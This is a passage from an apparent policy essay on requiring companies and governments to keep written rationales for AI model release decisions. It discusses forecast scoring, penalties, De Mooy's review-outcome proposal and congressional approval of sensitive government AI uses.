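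The failed forecast is not a mismatch, because something with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten. The written forecast becomes useful if the chief executive later recalls having thought the chances were even. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a single yes-or-no forecast, it is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The recorded forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, while the remembered one would score (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, making the error look about half as large.

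The reviewer would also mark down the missed September 1 review, even though the explanation to the board was accurate. Under the vague record, Fernhill could have claimed that a conversation in October counted as "regular review".

### Making a mismatch cost something

Michigan Public (2026) reports that the jury never decided the central questions in Musk's case, despite a three-week trial, because he sued too late. Delayed disclosure could cause the same problem if a damaging record came out after the deadline for suing. A law could avoid this by starting the time limit on the day of disclosure.

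Heavy penalties might backfire, because an executive who could lose a lot of money over a changed explanation has a strong incentive to sign a vague one. Companies also need to be able to change their minds. It would make more sense to punish a missing, late or uselessly vague record than a new reason that the company openly presents as new. Publicity might be enough of a penalty for many mismatches between recorded and later reasons, though a company with loyal customers could probably ignore it.

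De Mooy writes that a "transparency obligation that carries no consequence is a suggestion". For cases where government reviewers fail to report, De Mooy proposes notifying Congress or an inspector general, logging any extensions publicly, and ending the program unless the legislature renews it. Something similar could work for companies. A company that repeatedly missed its deadlines or signed empty statements could lose the right to seal its reasons and have to publish them at once.

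### Written rationales from the government

De Mooy was responding to an arrangement the White House discussed with AI companies in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that developers can voluntarily give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before release. The administration did not plan to publish the rules. While officials examine a model, the company would reportedly have to limit its employees' access to it.

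De Mooy would require every review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to justify their choice in writing against published standards. The developer would receive an explanation of the evidence and could appeal to another authority.

These rationales would have to meet a higher standard than a covert action finding, which must meet the statutory test but does not have to cite evidence. However, they would record why officials allowed a release, not why the company wanted one. They would also help little with models that a company never plans to release, where a record of the company's own reasons would be most useful.

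A proposal from the Institute for Law & AI would go further with the government's own AI. Congress would ban certain sensitive uses and then vote on individual exceptions, based on a detailed description of the system, its guardrails, its authorized users and the changes officials could make to it. Congress could therefore reject a use, whereas the Gang of Eight cannot reject a covert action. The description would cover what the government will do more than why. But a company could add a similar list of permitted changes to its own record, so that a model approved for 300 researchers could not gradually become one that runs the laboratory without anyone signing a new statement of reasons.
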